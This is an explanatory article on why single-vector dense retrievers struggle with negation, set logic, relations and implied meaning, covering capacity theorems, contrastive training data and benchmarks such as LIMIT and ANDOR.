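# Why dense retrievers and text embeddings miss logic, relations and implied meaning in queries

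## How a dense retriever works and what it is asked to respect

A dense retriever is a search system that represents each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding or vector, and answers a query by returning the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Search engines, question-answering systems and chatbots that look up passages before replying all use dense retrievers. Researchers have used vectors to search documents since latent semantic analysis in 1990, but for a long time the results were worse than those of plain word matching. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) helped reverse that. Its retriever, DPR, learned from pairs of questions and passages and beat word matching on four of five question-answering datasets. The exception was SQuAD, where people wrote the questions while looking at the passage, so the question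 and passage shared many words.

One of their examples shows where the gain comes from. A user asks who the bad guy is in The Lord of the Rings, and the passage with the answer calls Sauron a "villain". Word matching has trouble connecting the two terms, but a good encoder places them close together. This closeness mostly reflects topic, however, and people also want to exclude an aspect, combine several conditions, or find a text in which the tenant sued the landlord and not the other way round. Dense retrievers are much less dependable on such queries. The reasons are disputed, but the proposed explanations all start from how these systems turn text into a ranking.

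### From text to ranking

DPR is still the simplest example. Karpukhin and colleagues split English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. They ran each passage through BERT, a language model that produces one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), each influenced by the surrounding words. They kept only the vector for a marker that BERT places before the text, so 768 numbers represented the whole passage. Encoding the collection took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors (GPUs), and indexing the vectors took another 8.5 hours on one server. They did all this once, before any question arrived. At query time, a second BERT network encoded the question, and the index returned the 100 passages with the nearest vectors, handling 995 questions per second.

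That speed depends on preparing document vectors in advance, which is possible only if computing them never involves the query. The encoder therefore has to compress a passage without access to the question, and the system can compare the two texts only after reducing each to one vector.

Newer retrievers use the same design with a larger model. *Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) adapts large language models of the kind that power chatbots. These models process text from left to right, so each position's vector draws only on the words up to that point. The team therefore added a marker at the end of the text and used its vector, which draws on every word, to represent the text. Encoding queries in batches of 128 on one GPU took 0.2 to 1.3 milliseconds per query.

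The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the query vector $q$ and the document vector $d$:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

The numerator, the dot product, multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. It grows when both vectors have large values of the same sign in the same places. Dividing by the two lengths makes the score depend only on direction and keeps it between −1 and 1. Many systems scale every vector to length 1 beforehand, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine. DPR used the unscaled dot product, which did somewhat better in its tests.

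### What the training rewards

A language model fresh from predicting words does not place questions next to their answers. Contrastive training teaches it to, by pulling a query's vector towards a relevant document and pushing it away from others. The standard loss, InfoNCE, takes its name from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which treated the task as picking the one correct item out of a set. Let $s_0$ be the similarity score between a query and a relevant document, and let $s_1$ to $s_n$ be the query's scores with $n$ irrelevant documents (the negatives). The loss is then:

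$$L=-\log p,\qquad p=\frac{e^{s_0/\tau}}{\sum_{i=0}^{n}e^{s_i/\tau}}$$

The exponentials turn scores into positive weights. The fraction $p$ is the relevant document's share of the total weight, which one can read as the probability of choosing that document. The negative logarithm is zero when this probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in score affect the weights. Shrestha and colleagues used 0.01, which makes the effect large.

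Suppose the relevant document scores 0.80 and the only negative scores 0.79. With $\tau=0.01$, the probability of the right choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31, so the model can still learn from the pair. If the negative scores 0.60 instead, the loss drops to about two billionths and the model learns next to nothing. The choice of negatives therefore matters a great deal, and *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) surveys the ways to make it. The easiest negatives to obtain are the relevant documents of other queries in the same training batch, but most of these soon score too low to teach the model much. Hard negatives, which are irrelevant documents that closely resemble relevant ones, keep the loss large enough for the model to go on learning.

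Karpukhin and colleagues measured the effect of adding a hard negative, a passage that shares many words with the question but lacks the answer. They used Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. With 127 batch negatives per question, the top 20 passages included the answer for 73.0% of questions. Adding one hard negative per question raised this to 78.0%. Shrestha and colleagues gave each query 15 hard negatives and pooled the documents across a batch of 32 queries, so each query was compared with 512 documents.

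When negatives are picked by resemblance, some of them are relevant documents that nobody labelled. Wischounig and colleagues cite an estimate that 70% of the top-ranked unlabelled passages in one large collection are relevant. Training can also fail to teach a model to use the "not" in a query, because the loss only measures how well the model separates the relevant document from the negatives it is given. If none of those negatives is on the right topic and wrong solely because of the "not", the model can drive the loss to zero while ignoring the word.

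### Word matching, late interaction and rerankers

BM25, the standard word-matching formula, dates from the 1990s and is still the usual yardstick. In the notation of Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, a document $D$ gets the following score for a query $Q$:

$$\sum_{t\in Q}\mathrm{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|D|/\mathrm{avgdl}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the query's words $t$, and $f(t,D)$ counts how often each word occurs in the document. IDF gives rarer words more weight. In a collection of a million documents, a word found in 100 of them weighs 9.2 and a word found in 100,000 weighs 2.2. The constant $k_1$ makes each repeated occurrence of a word add less than the one before, and $b$ corrects for documents longer than the average, avgdl. Word order does not affect the score, and "not" has little weight because it is a common word.

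A late-interaction retriever keeps the vectors that a dense retriever throws away. ColBERT, which Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, introduced, stores one vector per token. For each token of the query it finds the most similar token in the document, and it adds up these best matches:

$$S(q,d)=\sum_i \max_j\; q_i\cdot d_j$$

Late-interaction models still encode documents in advance, but their indexes are much larger. For a collection of page images, *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) reports an index of 8,789 gigabytes, more than two thousand times the size of a single-vector index.

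A reranker feeds the query and a document into one model together, so every word of one can affect how the model represents every word of the other. It encodes nothing in advance and repeats this process for each candidate, so search services run it on a short list from a faster first-stage retrieval system. The table compares typical times. The figures for dense retrievers come from *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues, 2026), which used different hardware and smaller collections, so only the rough proportions are meaningful.

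| System | What it compares | Time per query | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Shared words, weighted by rarity | 62 ms over 8.8 million passages | Khattab and Zaharia |
| Dense retriever | One query vector with one vector per document | 12 to 240 ms, depending on the model, over at most 414,000 documents | Abdallah and colleagues |
| Late interaction (ColBERT) | Each query token with every document token | 458 ms over 8.8 million passages | Khattab and Zaharia |
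| Reranker (BERT, smaller version) | All words of both texts jointly | 10,700 ms for 1,000 candidates | Khattab and Zaharia |

At the reranker's speed, scoring all 8.8 million passages for a single query would take about 26 hours. Commercial services have made it cheaper to rerank short lists. Gruber (2026), in *Decision Models as Rerankers*, paid between \$0.99 and \$5.05 to rerank the candidates for 1,000 queries with four of the best current models. With dense retrievers, indexing takes much of the time. Abdallah and colleagues needed under four minutes to index their twelve collections for BM25 and 40 hours for one of the larger dense models.

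A reranker also can't recover relevant passages that are missing from its candidate list. In Khattab and Zaharia's experiment, the official BM25 list of 1,000 candidates contained 81.4% of the relevant passages. When ColBERT searched the whole collection instead, its top 1,000 results contained 96.8%.

### Scoring a ranked list

Those percentages are values of Recall@1000. Recall@k is the share of all relevant documents that appear among the first k results. If a query has three relevant documents and a system ranks one 2nd, one 5th and one outside the top ten, Recall@3 is 1/3 and Recall@10 is 2/3. When a query has more than k relevant documents, Recall@k cannot reach 1. With 40 relevant documents, for example, Recall@20 cannot exceed 0.5. DPR's "top-20 accuracy" is more lenient, because a question counts as a success if at least one of the 20 passages contains the answer.

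NDCG@10 also depends on position. A relevant document at rank $i$ adds $1/\log_2(i+1)$ to the score, which is 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2 and 0.39 at rank 5. The list above scores 0.63 + 0.39 = 1.02. A perfect list, with the relevant documents at ranks 1, 2 and 3, would score 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13. NDCG@10 is the first score divided by the second, or 0.48. If the same two documents were at ranks 1 and 2, Recall@10 would still be 0.67, but NDCG@10 would be 0.77. When judges grade relevance on a scale, the grade replaces the 1 in the numerator. Many papers multiply NDCG@10 by 100 and report it in points.

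Neither measure distinguishes between kinds of error. If someone asks for articles on vitamin D that don't discuss bone health, an article on bone health lowers the system's score as much as an article on tax law at the same rank.

A high score on one type of query is also weak evidence of performance on another. On 13 test sets from BEIR, a standard collection, Shrestha and colleagues' strongest dense retriever reached 62.5 points, and the best of three rerankers lowered that to 61.4. With a weaker retriever, the same reranker raised the score from 59.6 to 61.8. So on these queries, a retriever that uses one vector per text can rank documents about as well as the rerankers tested, which process the query and document together. But Degenhart, Timman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* that BEIR's queries are mostly topical. Relevance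 for such queries depends on similar content, which the vectors capture well.

### Logic, relations and implied meaning

Logical constraints are easier to define than the other hard demands on a retriever. Degenhart and colleagues treat them as operations on sets. If A is the set of documents that meet one condition and B the set that meets another, "A and B" asks for their intersection, "A or B" for their union, and "A but not B" for the documents in A that are not in B. A query of this form is called a set query. A document either belongs in the answer or doesn't, but similarity is a matter of degree, so a document that matches two conditions closely and fails a third can score higher than one that meets all three but matches each less closely.

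Relational structure is how the parts of a text connect, such as who did what to whom, the order of steps in a procedure, or which event caused which. "The bank sued the regulator" and "The regulator sued the bank" contain the same words but describe different lawsuits. BM25 ignores word order, so it gives the two sentences identical scores for any query. A neural encoder takes word order into account, so it could in principle tell them apart.

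Implied meaning is what a reader infers but the text never states. *Position* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what embeddings should capture, takes examples from linguistics. "Bart managed to pass the test" suggests that success was unexpected, and "Sam quit smoking" takes for granted that Sam used to smoke. The paper also includes a speaker's attitude and the social signals in a choice of words. The abstract message of a whole text can be implied too. For example, a story about a fox and some grapes can make a general point about disappointment without containing the word.

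Implied meaning overlaps with entailment, in which the truth of one text guarantees, or in looser everyday use supports, the truth of another. Entailment can hold in only one direction. "Two sisters are playing a cello duet" entails "People are making music", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first, because people can make music without a cello. A person looking for evidence that people are making music can therefore use the first sentence, but the reverse search fails. Cosine similarity is symmetric in $q$ and $d$, so a retriever that encodes all texts in the same way gives the pair the same score whichever sentence is the query, and no threshold on that score can accept the pair in one direction and reject it in the other.

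This argument has limits. DPR encodes questions and passages with two different networks, so swapping the texts can change the vectors and therefore the score. Ranking also compares documents with one another rather than with a threshold, so the general sentence does no harm to someone looking for a duet if a better document ranks above it.

### A query about vitamin D

*Enhancing Retrieval Systems with Inference-Time Logical Reasoning* (Faltings, Wei and Bao, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a query about the benefits of vitamin D other than bone health. Suppose an encoder registers only which topics a text mentions, along three axes: vitamin D, bone and immunity. The query mentions vitamin D and bone, so its vector is (1,1,0). An article on vitamin D and bones has the same vector, while an article on vitamin D and immunity has the vector (1,0,1).

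The bone article's vector points in the same direction as the query's, so it scores 1.0. For the immunity article, the dot product is 1 and each vector has length √2, so the score is 1/2. The article the user wanted to exclude scores twice as high because the query names the topic to exclude. BM25 makes the same error, since "bone" and "health" occur in the unwanted article.

Leaving bone out of the query vector gives (1,0,0), which scores both articles at 0.71. Giving bone a negative sign instead, as in (1,−1,0), lowers the bone article to 0 and leaves the immunity article at 0.5. The cosine formula therefore allows exclusions, at least in this tiny space, but the encoder would have to turn the words "other than" into a reversed sign on the right axis and leave the other axes alone.

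Real encoders do more than count topics. Their vectors have hundreds or thousands of unlabeled coordinates, and a phrase such as "other than" does shift them, but how far and whether in the right direction has to be measured. The final score may also not reflect everything a model has computed. For each of two dense retrievers, Clavié and colleagues took the token vectors before they are merged into a single vector, broke them down into 32,768 word-like features and ranked documents by applying BM25 to those features. In both cases, this ranking beat the retriever's own cosine ranking.

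Researchers explain these failures in different ways, and the explanations can all be true. Some argue that a single vector has too little capacity, because its number of dimensions limits which sets of documents a query can rank at the top, a result that *NeoMME* (2026) summarises. Others, including Sun and colleagues, blame training data that reward shared wording and literal equivalence but seldom anything subtler. Still others think a separate component should handle logic, and Faltings and colleagues, for example, use one to split a query into parts and combine the scores.

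## The case that one vector cannot hold enough

A collection contains an enormous number of possible answer sets, and a dense retriever can return a given set only if some query vector scores exactly those documents highest. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) argued that when the number of dimensions (coordinates per vector) is fixed, no such query vector exists for some sets, whatever the training data and however capable the language model that produces the vectors. On this view, queries with "and", "or" and "not" fail because they call for more different sets than one vector per text can single out.

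### The dimension theorem

Suppose users may ask for any $k$ of the $n$ documents in a collection. The number of such sets is $\binom{n}{k}$, which is 4,950 for pairs from 100 documents. Suppose also that every vector has $d$ dimensions and length 1, and that each set of $k$ documents has a query vector that scores every document in the set at least $2\gamma$ above every document outside it. This gap of $2\gamma$ is the margin. Under these conditions, Weller and colleagues proved that

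$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}$$

The proof packs small balls into a large one. Take two different answer sets, S and T, with query vectors $u_S$ and $u_T$. The sets are the same size, so S contains some document $a$ that is not in T, and T contains some document $b$ that is not in S. The first query scores $a$ at least $2\gamma$ above $b$, and the second scores $b$ at least $2\gamma$ above $a$. Adding the two inequalities gives

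$$(u_S-u_T)\cdot(a-b)\ge 4\gamma$$

A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, and $a-b$ has length at most 2 because $a$ and $b$ each have length 1. The query vectors must therefore lie at least $2\gamma$ apart, so balls of radius $\gamma$ around them do not overlap. These balls all fit inside a ball of radius $1+\gamma$ around the origin. In $d$ dimensions, volume grows with the $d$-th power of the radius, so the large ball can hold at most $((1+\gamma)/\gamma)^d$ small ones. Each answer set has its own ball, so there are at most that many answer sets.

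A set of 100 documents has 4,950 possible pairs, so with $\gamma=0.1$ the condition requires $11^d$ to be at least 4,950. Since $11^3$ is 1,331 and $11^4$ is 14,641, at least 4 dimensions are necessary. At the same margin, the formula gives a minimum of 52 dimensions for returning any 10 of a million documents, and 425 for any 100 of a million. Common embedding models have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, so the formula alone does not rule out their returning any list of ten.

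The formula gives only a lower limit. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that to reach the best possible margin, a retriever needs a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(n/k)$, and that this many is also enough. For lists of ten, this requirement grows by only 60% when the collection grows from a million documents to a billion. The size of the collection therefore matters much less than the length of the answer lists.

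They also proved that if every set of $k$ documents must have its own query vector, $\gamma$ cannot exceed about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, however many dimensions the vectors have. A margin of $\gamma=0.1$ is therefore impossible for lists longer than about 25, so the figure of 425 dimensions for lists of 100 is too optimistic.

### Why the theorem includes a margin

The first version of the paper used a different measure, sign rank. It is calculated from a table with a row for each query and a column for each document. Each entry is +1 if the document is relevant to the query and −1 if it is not. The sign rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which dot products can reproduce all the signs. Weller and colleagues showed that the number of dimensions needed for a perfect ranking is at least the sign rank minus one. Sign rank can be arbitrarily high, so for any number of dimensions there is a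 retrieval task that no single-vector system with that many dimensions can perform.

For the table that contains every set of $k$ documents, however, mathematicians had known since 1985 that the sign rank depends only on $k$. Bangachev and colleagues put it at $2k+1$, so five dimensions are enough to retrieve any pair from a collection of any size. But sign rank requires only that relevant documents score higher than the rest, however small the margin. For pairs from 50,000 documents, the known five-dimensional construction guarantees a margin of only about $7\times10^{-21}$. An ordinary 32-bit number keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding would destroy the ranking.

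The version that Weller and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 therefore requires a margin, which is a stricter and more realistic condition on the vectors. With a wide margin, a retriever still returns the right documents after small changes to a text, and the index can store the vectors at lower precision.

The older argument still applies to long lists, because ranking any set of $k$ documents above the rest takes at least $2k$ dimensions, even with unlimited precision. A retriever with 768 dimensions therefore cannot return every possible set of 385 documents from a collection of a few thousand.

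### Vectors fitted directly to the answers

A real retriever computes its vectors from text, so its failures may come from the encoder rather than the geometry of the vectors. To test the geometry alone, Weller and colleagues removed the encoder. They gave random starting vectors to $n$ documents and to one query for every possible pair of documents, with that pair as the query's correct answer. An optimiser then adjusted all the vectors directly, using the correct answers as training data. No real retriever has this advantage, so these "free embeddings" should show the best that a given number of dimensions allows.

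The training loss was InfoNCE, with all the other documents as negatives. For each number of dimensions, the team added documents one at a time until the optimiser could no longer get every query right. They call the number of documents at that point the critical $n$. It was 10 for 4 dimensions, 36 for 10, 120 for 20, 261 for 30 and 626 for 45, the largest size they list. A cubic curve fits the results almost perfectly:

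$$n_{\text{critical}}=-10.5322+4.0309\,d+0.0520\,d^2+0.0037\,d^3$$

Extended to the sizes of real embeddings, the curve gives a critical $n$ of about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions, 1.7 million for 768, 4 million for 1,024 and 250 million for 4,096. A web search engine indexes billions of pages, so on this estimate even the largest common embeddings could not return every possible pair of pages, let alone every set of ten.

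The estimate is shaky, though, because it extrapolates a curve fitted on at most 45 dimensions to sizes ninety times larger, and because the curve depends on the loss. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no decision. The optimiser then needed close to the theoretical minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. The sigmoid loss also produced wider margins than InfoNCE, which counts against Weller and colleagues' suggestion that InfoNCE might need more dimensions because it optimises for the widest margin.

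The cubic curve therefore describes what optimisation with InfoNCE achieves, which is less than the geometry allows. It may still be a fair guide to current practice, since developers of text retrievers rarely use the sigmoid loss, which has given them worse results.

### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues also turned the argument into a plain-English test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing what one invented person likes, such as Hawaiian pizza or sports cars. The team generated the likes with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, and cleaned the list down to 1,850. No person has more than about 50 likes. Each of the 1,000 queries has the form "who likes X" and exactly two correct answers.

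The test is difficult because of how the answers overlap. They all come from the same 46 people, who form 1,035 possible pairs, so the 1,000 queries cover nearly every pair. The other 49,954 people are distractors. A smaller version of the test contains only the 46 people who appear in the answers.

The table gives the results of Weller and colleagues for six single-vector models, one late-interaction model and BM25, in percent.

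| System | Type | Recall@100, 50,000 documents | Recall@2, 46 documents | Recall@20, 46 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | Single vector, 4,096 dimensions | 18.9 | 54.3 | 97.7 |
| GritLM | Single vector, 4,096 dimensions | 12.9 | 38.4 | 90.5 |
| Gemini Embedding | Single vector, 3,072 dimensions | 10.0 | 33.7 | 87.9 |
| E5-Mistral | Single vector, 4,096 dimensions | 8.3 | 29.5 | 85.2 |
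| Qwen3 Embedding | Single vector, 4,096 dimensions | 4.8 | 19.0 | 73.8 |
| Snowflake Arctic | Single vector, 1,024 dimensions | 3.3 | 19.4 | 76.0 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | Late interaction | 54.8 | 83.5 | 99.1 |
| BM25 | Word matching | 93.6 | 97.8 | 100.0 |

These scores are very low for such simple questions. On the full collection, the best single-vector model placed fewer than a fifth of the correct people among its first 100 results. Scores on the small version look better partly because guessing is easier there. Picking 20 of the 46 people at random would include 43% of the answers. BEIR results did not predict these low scores. Qwen3 Embedding had the highest BEIR average of the six models but the second-lowest recall on the full LIMIT.

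Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries from the small version in one prompt, and it answered every query correctly. Like a reranker, it could process the queries and documents together.

BM25 does well because it in effect gives every word in the vocabulary its own dimension, so for "who likes quokkas" it only has to find the documents that contain "quokkas". Its success on the original test comes from this repeated wording. When the team replaced the liked things in the small collection with synonyms, such as "glasses" with "spectacles", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, to below that of most single-vector models, while Qwen3 Embedding's fell by 38.9%.

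The evidence that dimensions cause the low scores is mixed. Cutting vectors short lowered scores. Promptriever's recall on the full collection fell from 18.9% with all 4,096 dimensions to 12.8% with 1,024 and 1.8% with 256. But cutting also damages a model that was not trained for it, and models of equal size differ widely. Promptriever and Qwen3 Embedding both have 4,096 dimensions, but one scored about four times as high as the other. Free embeddings solve the small version with only 12 dimensions, though training a real model on similar queries barely helped.

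A single vector also has enough storage space. Recording which 50 of 1,850 things a person likes takes about 330 bits, and a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536. But the encoder has to arrange that information so that a single dot product can pick out any one of the likes for an unseen query.

### Logical operators multiply the answer sets

LIMIT's queries contain no "and", "or" or "not". Its 1,850 likes allow 1,850 questions of the form "who likes X". The form "who likes X and Y" allows 1.7 million, and adding "X or Y" and "X but not Y" brings the total for two likes to 6.8 million. Three likes joined by "and" allow over a billion. Many of these questions have the same answer or none, but the number of sets a system may have to return still grows far faster than the number of things the documents mention.

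Queries with "or" are especially demanding. If every document has a feature that no other document shares, such as its title, a query can specify any $k$ documents by joining their features with "or". To answer every such query, a system must meet the theorem's condition that every set of $k$ documents has a query vector. Weller and colleagues point to QUEST, a dataset of set queries that includes requests such as "Moths or Insects or Arthropods of Guadeloupe".

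Most benchmarks test few of these combinations. For each query, Weller and colleagues added up how much its answer set overlaps with those of the other queries. The average total was 28.5 for LIMIT but 0.6 or less for four established datasets, including zero for Natural Questions. A retriever can do well on such datasets without being able to regroup the same documents in many different ways.

*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for one family of logical queries. Each query has $m$ conditions, and a document can meet each condition in any of several ways, as in "(red or orange) and (wool or cotton)". To rank all the right documents first, a single-vector system needs a number of dimensions that grows exponentially with $m$, while the storage a late-interaction system needs grows no faster than $m^6$.

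The jacket query shows why several vectors help. Suppose the score from a single vector counts matching features. A red and orange polyester jacket has two matches, the same as a red wool jacket, although it fails the second condition. A late-interaction system can use one query vector for each bracket. It takes only the best match for each query vector, so red and orange together count once, and then adds up the results. The polyester jacket gets 1 and the wool jacket gets 2. Taking the maximum acts as "or", and adding acts as "and" because the sum is highest only when every bracket has a match.

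A cleverer single-vector encoder could do better than counting, but the theorem shows that in the worst case even the best one has too few dimensions. That worst case is far from ordinary search, because the construction uses $4\cdot17^6\,m^3$ yes-or-no features per document for a query with $m$ conditions, or 772 million for two conditions. The theorem therefore describes how the number of dimensions needed grows, but it does not give a size at which real retrievers fail.

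ANDOR, a test built by Agarwal and colleagues, is closer to practice, with 50,000 invented products and shopping queries of this form. Late-interaction models scored two to ten times as high as single-vector models before training on the task, and about twice as high after it. The gap also appeared in Jina Embeddings v4, which learned to produce both kinds of output in the same training run. Because both outputs had the same training data, the data are a less likely explanation for the gap. The comparison doesn't rule out that a single vector is harder to train.

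### Chains of relations

*SeedER* (Shirzad, Wenkel and colleagues, 2026) extends the capacity argument to knowledge graphs, which store facts as labelled links between entities. In one example, the question is which drugs treat Alzheimer's disease through the cholinergic pathway. The answer, donepezil, shares no words with the question, but a search can find it by following links from the disease to a gene, then to the pathway and then to the drug.

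A dense retriever has to find donepezil using a vector computed before anyone asked the question. Other questions may lead to the same drug from any other entity, through any other chain of links. The drug's vector would need to encode where all of those chains begin, which amounts to describing much of the graph.

The theorem applies to random graphs with $n$ entities and at least three types of link, where each entity has exactly one outgoing link of each type. A query names a starting entity and a sequence of link types to follow. If the correct entity must always be among the top $B$ results, the average entity needs on the order of $\frac{n}{B}\log\frac{n}{B}$ bits, provided that the scoring rule does not itself contain the graph.

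The proof is easiest to follow when the correct entity has to rank first. Take any two entities, $a$ and $b$, and suppose their vectors were compatible with two graphs in which the first type of link leads from the same starting point to different entities, $x$ in one graph and $y$ in the other. In a well-connected graph, some further sequence of links leads both from $x$ to $a$ and from $y$ to $b$. The query that follows the first link and then this sequence has the answer $a$ in one graph and $b$ in the other. But the two vectors are the same in both graphs, so the same entity scores higher in both, which is wrong for one of them. The vectors of any two entities must therefore determine where the first type of link leads from every starting point in the graph.

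For a graph with 129,375 entities, the size of a medical graph that Shirzad and colleagues use, the theorem's leading term is about half a million bits per entity. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has only 65,536 bits. The proof allows any method of comparing a query with an entity, so late interaction can overcome this limit only if its extra vectors supply the missing bits.

A system that works on the graph after the query arrives needs to store far less. Shirzad and colleagues show that a small neural network can mark the starting entity and then, at each step, pass the mark along the type of link given in the query. The entity marked at the end is the answer, and each entity has to hold only about $\log n$ bits during the process.

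Their practical system, SeedER, first collects up to 500 promising entities around the query's starting points and then runs a neural network over the links between them. On questions about the medical graph, it placed 79.4% of the correct answers in its top 20, compared with 44.1% for dense retrieval with the same Qwen embeddings. SeedER also learned from the benchmark's training questions, so the gain may not come entirely from access to the links. The theorem doesn't show how much of the gap comes from capacity, because it assumes random links and chains that grow longer with the graph, while medical knowledge is more regular and many questions take only a few steps.

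### Where the theorem stops

The dimension theorem applies when users might want any possible set of $k$ documents. A collection of 50,000 documents contains more than $10^{311}$ sets of 100, and people will only ever ask for a tiny fraction of them. The theorem also gives no way to tell which sets will be impossible to retrieve. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that embedding models may perfectly handle some tasks that involve instructions or reasoning. They designed LIMIT with the theorem in mind, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that the theory does not show that LIMIT's own table of answers needs many dimensions.

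The theorem also covers only perfect results, and a user who wants ten good articles may not mind if one of them is off topic. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) gives a related result that allows mistakes, for comparisons of the form "A is closer to B than to C". When an embedding has too small a fraction of the original data's dimensions, the share of comparisons it gets right can fall to nearly 50%, the level of guessing. The paper's experiments use synthetic data with 128 to 1,024 original dimensions. Nobody knows how many dimensions real users' relevance judgments would need, so the result does not directly set a limit for search engines.

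Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, measured capacity on the answer sets in existing benchmarks. They kept the document vectors from two embedding models fixed and used each query's known answers to search for a query vector that would rank the relevant documents above all the others. These vectors achieved an average recall of at least 95% on nearly all of the 20 datasets, even with a small model of 768 dimensions. The clear exception was a collection of COVID-19 research, where half of the queries have 529 or more relevant documents. The theorem predicts the most trouble for lists that long. On the other datasets, suitable query vectors nearly always existed, but the search found them using the known answers, which a real query encoder does not have.

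## The case that training is at fault

A query encoder has only the words of the query, unlike the search that Wikum and colleagues ran, and how it represents them depends on its training examples. Researchers who blame training argue that these examples almost never reward attention to a "not", to who did what to whom, or to what a text implies. In their view, an ordinary vector can represent such distinctions, but encoders ignore them because they were of little use in training.

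### How an encoder can succeed on topic alone

For the earlier query about the benefits of vitamin D other than bone health, an encoder that registers only topics gives the relevant document, the article on immunity, a score of 0.5. Negatives drawn at random will be about unrelated topics, such as tax law or football, and score 0. At a temperature of 0.05, each of them gets $e^{-10}$, or 0.000045, of the relevant article's weight. With 31 such negatives the loss is 0.0014, so training on this example barely changes the encoder, even though it has treated a request to leave out bone health as a request for it.

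When we add the article on vitamin D and bones as a hard negative, it scores 1.0 and the loss rises to 10. Matching on topic is no longer enough to keep the loss low, but the encoder can still do so by reversing the sign on the bone axis. The query vector (1,−1,0) lowers the bone article's score to 0 and brings the loss back down to 0.0015. Three dimensions are enough to represent this exclusion, so the failure in this toy case comes entirely from the choice of negatives.

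If every training query that names two topics excludes the second, as "benefits of vitamin D other than bone health" does, the encoder can learn to treat the second topic as unwanted while ignoring the words "other than". It would then fail on "benefits of vitamin D, especially for bone health". To prevent this, training needs both queries with the same two articles, one on bone health and one on other benefits, so that the relevant article for one query is the hard negative for the other. Choosing hard negatives by similarity alone does not produce such pairs, because someone also has to write the queries.

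### What the usual training data contain

Sun and colleagues make the broader version of the argument by reviewing the main kinds of training data. Some methods need no labels. SimCSE, for instance, encodes the same sentence twice with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and treats the two results as a matching pair. This teaches an encoder to ignore small disturbances, but teaches it nothing about what the writer meant. Collections of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity are small and consist mostly of paraphrases. Search collections such as Natural Questions and MS MARCO, which pairs Bing queries with passages, are much larger, but a passage in them counts as relevant because it is about the thing the user asked for. Few examples in any of these sources depend on a speaker's stance or an unstated assumption.

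Developers have had little reason to change this, because the standard tests reward the same skills. BEIR tests mostly topical search. MTEB, a larger suite that also covers classification and clustering, seldom checks whether a retrieved text shares a given attitude or intention. Sun and colleagues add that developers compete on public leaderboards, and that test data has leaked into training and inflated some scores.

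Entailment data seem to be an exception, because annotators have marked hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs according to whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Sun and colleagues object that many of the entailment pairs are close to rewordings, such as "A boy is jumping on a skateboard" and "The boy does a skateboarding trick". Yet even here the entailment runs only one way, since a skateboarding trick need not involve a jump. Contrastive training usually loses that direction because it treats the pair simply as two texts that belong together.

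Training that treats entailment as similarity also pulls together texts that don't entail each other. "Two sisters are playing a cello duet" and "Three men are drumming in a park" both entail "People are making music". Suppose training raises the cosine of each with the general sentence to 0.9, an angle of 26°. The two specific sentences can then be at most 52° apart, so their cosine is at least $2(0.9)^2-1=0.62$. This makes the drumming sentence a fairly close match for a search about cello duets. Training on negative pairs can push the cosine below 0.62 only by moving at least one of the two sentences away from the general one.

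Entailment data still gives the encoder some practice with negation, because many training recipes use the contradicting sentence as a hard negative, and contradictions often differ from the original by a "no" or a "not". Sun and colleagues want far more examples of this type, in which two texts share most of their wording but imply different things. They suggest that language models could write them, following categories developed by linguists.

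### The pilot study

Sun and colleagues tested how well 14 current embedding models capture implied meaning, using seven datasets. Three come from the Pragmatics Understanding Benchmark (PUB), which covers what speakers imply, what they take for granted and what their expressions refer to. The other four cover political stance, veiled hate speech, social bias and the leaning of news articles. For most tasks, the team trained a simple classifier on the vectors. For five PUB tasks, it instead chose the answer option whose vector was most similar to the question's.

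The main baseline was a bag of tokens, which counts the word pieces in a text but ignores their order. A second baseline guessed labels at random, in proportion to how common each was. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | What the system has to decide | Random | Bag of tokens | Best embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUB, implicature | What a speaker suggests without saying it | 48.5 | 56.5 | 80.3 (Linq-Mistral) |
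| PUB, presupposition | What a speaker takes for granted | 54.1 | 75.3 | 87.7 (Linq-Mistral) |
| PUB, reference | What an expression points to | 38.8 | 48.2 | 70.4 (Linq-Mistral) |
| P-Stance | Whether a writer supports or opposes a politician | 51.3 | 73.4 | 83.7 (OpenAI-Large) |
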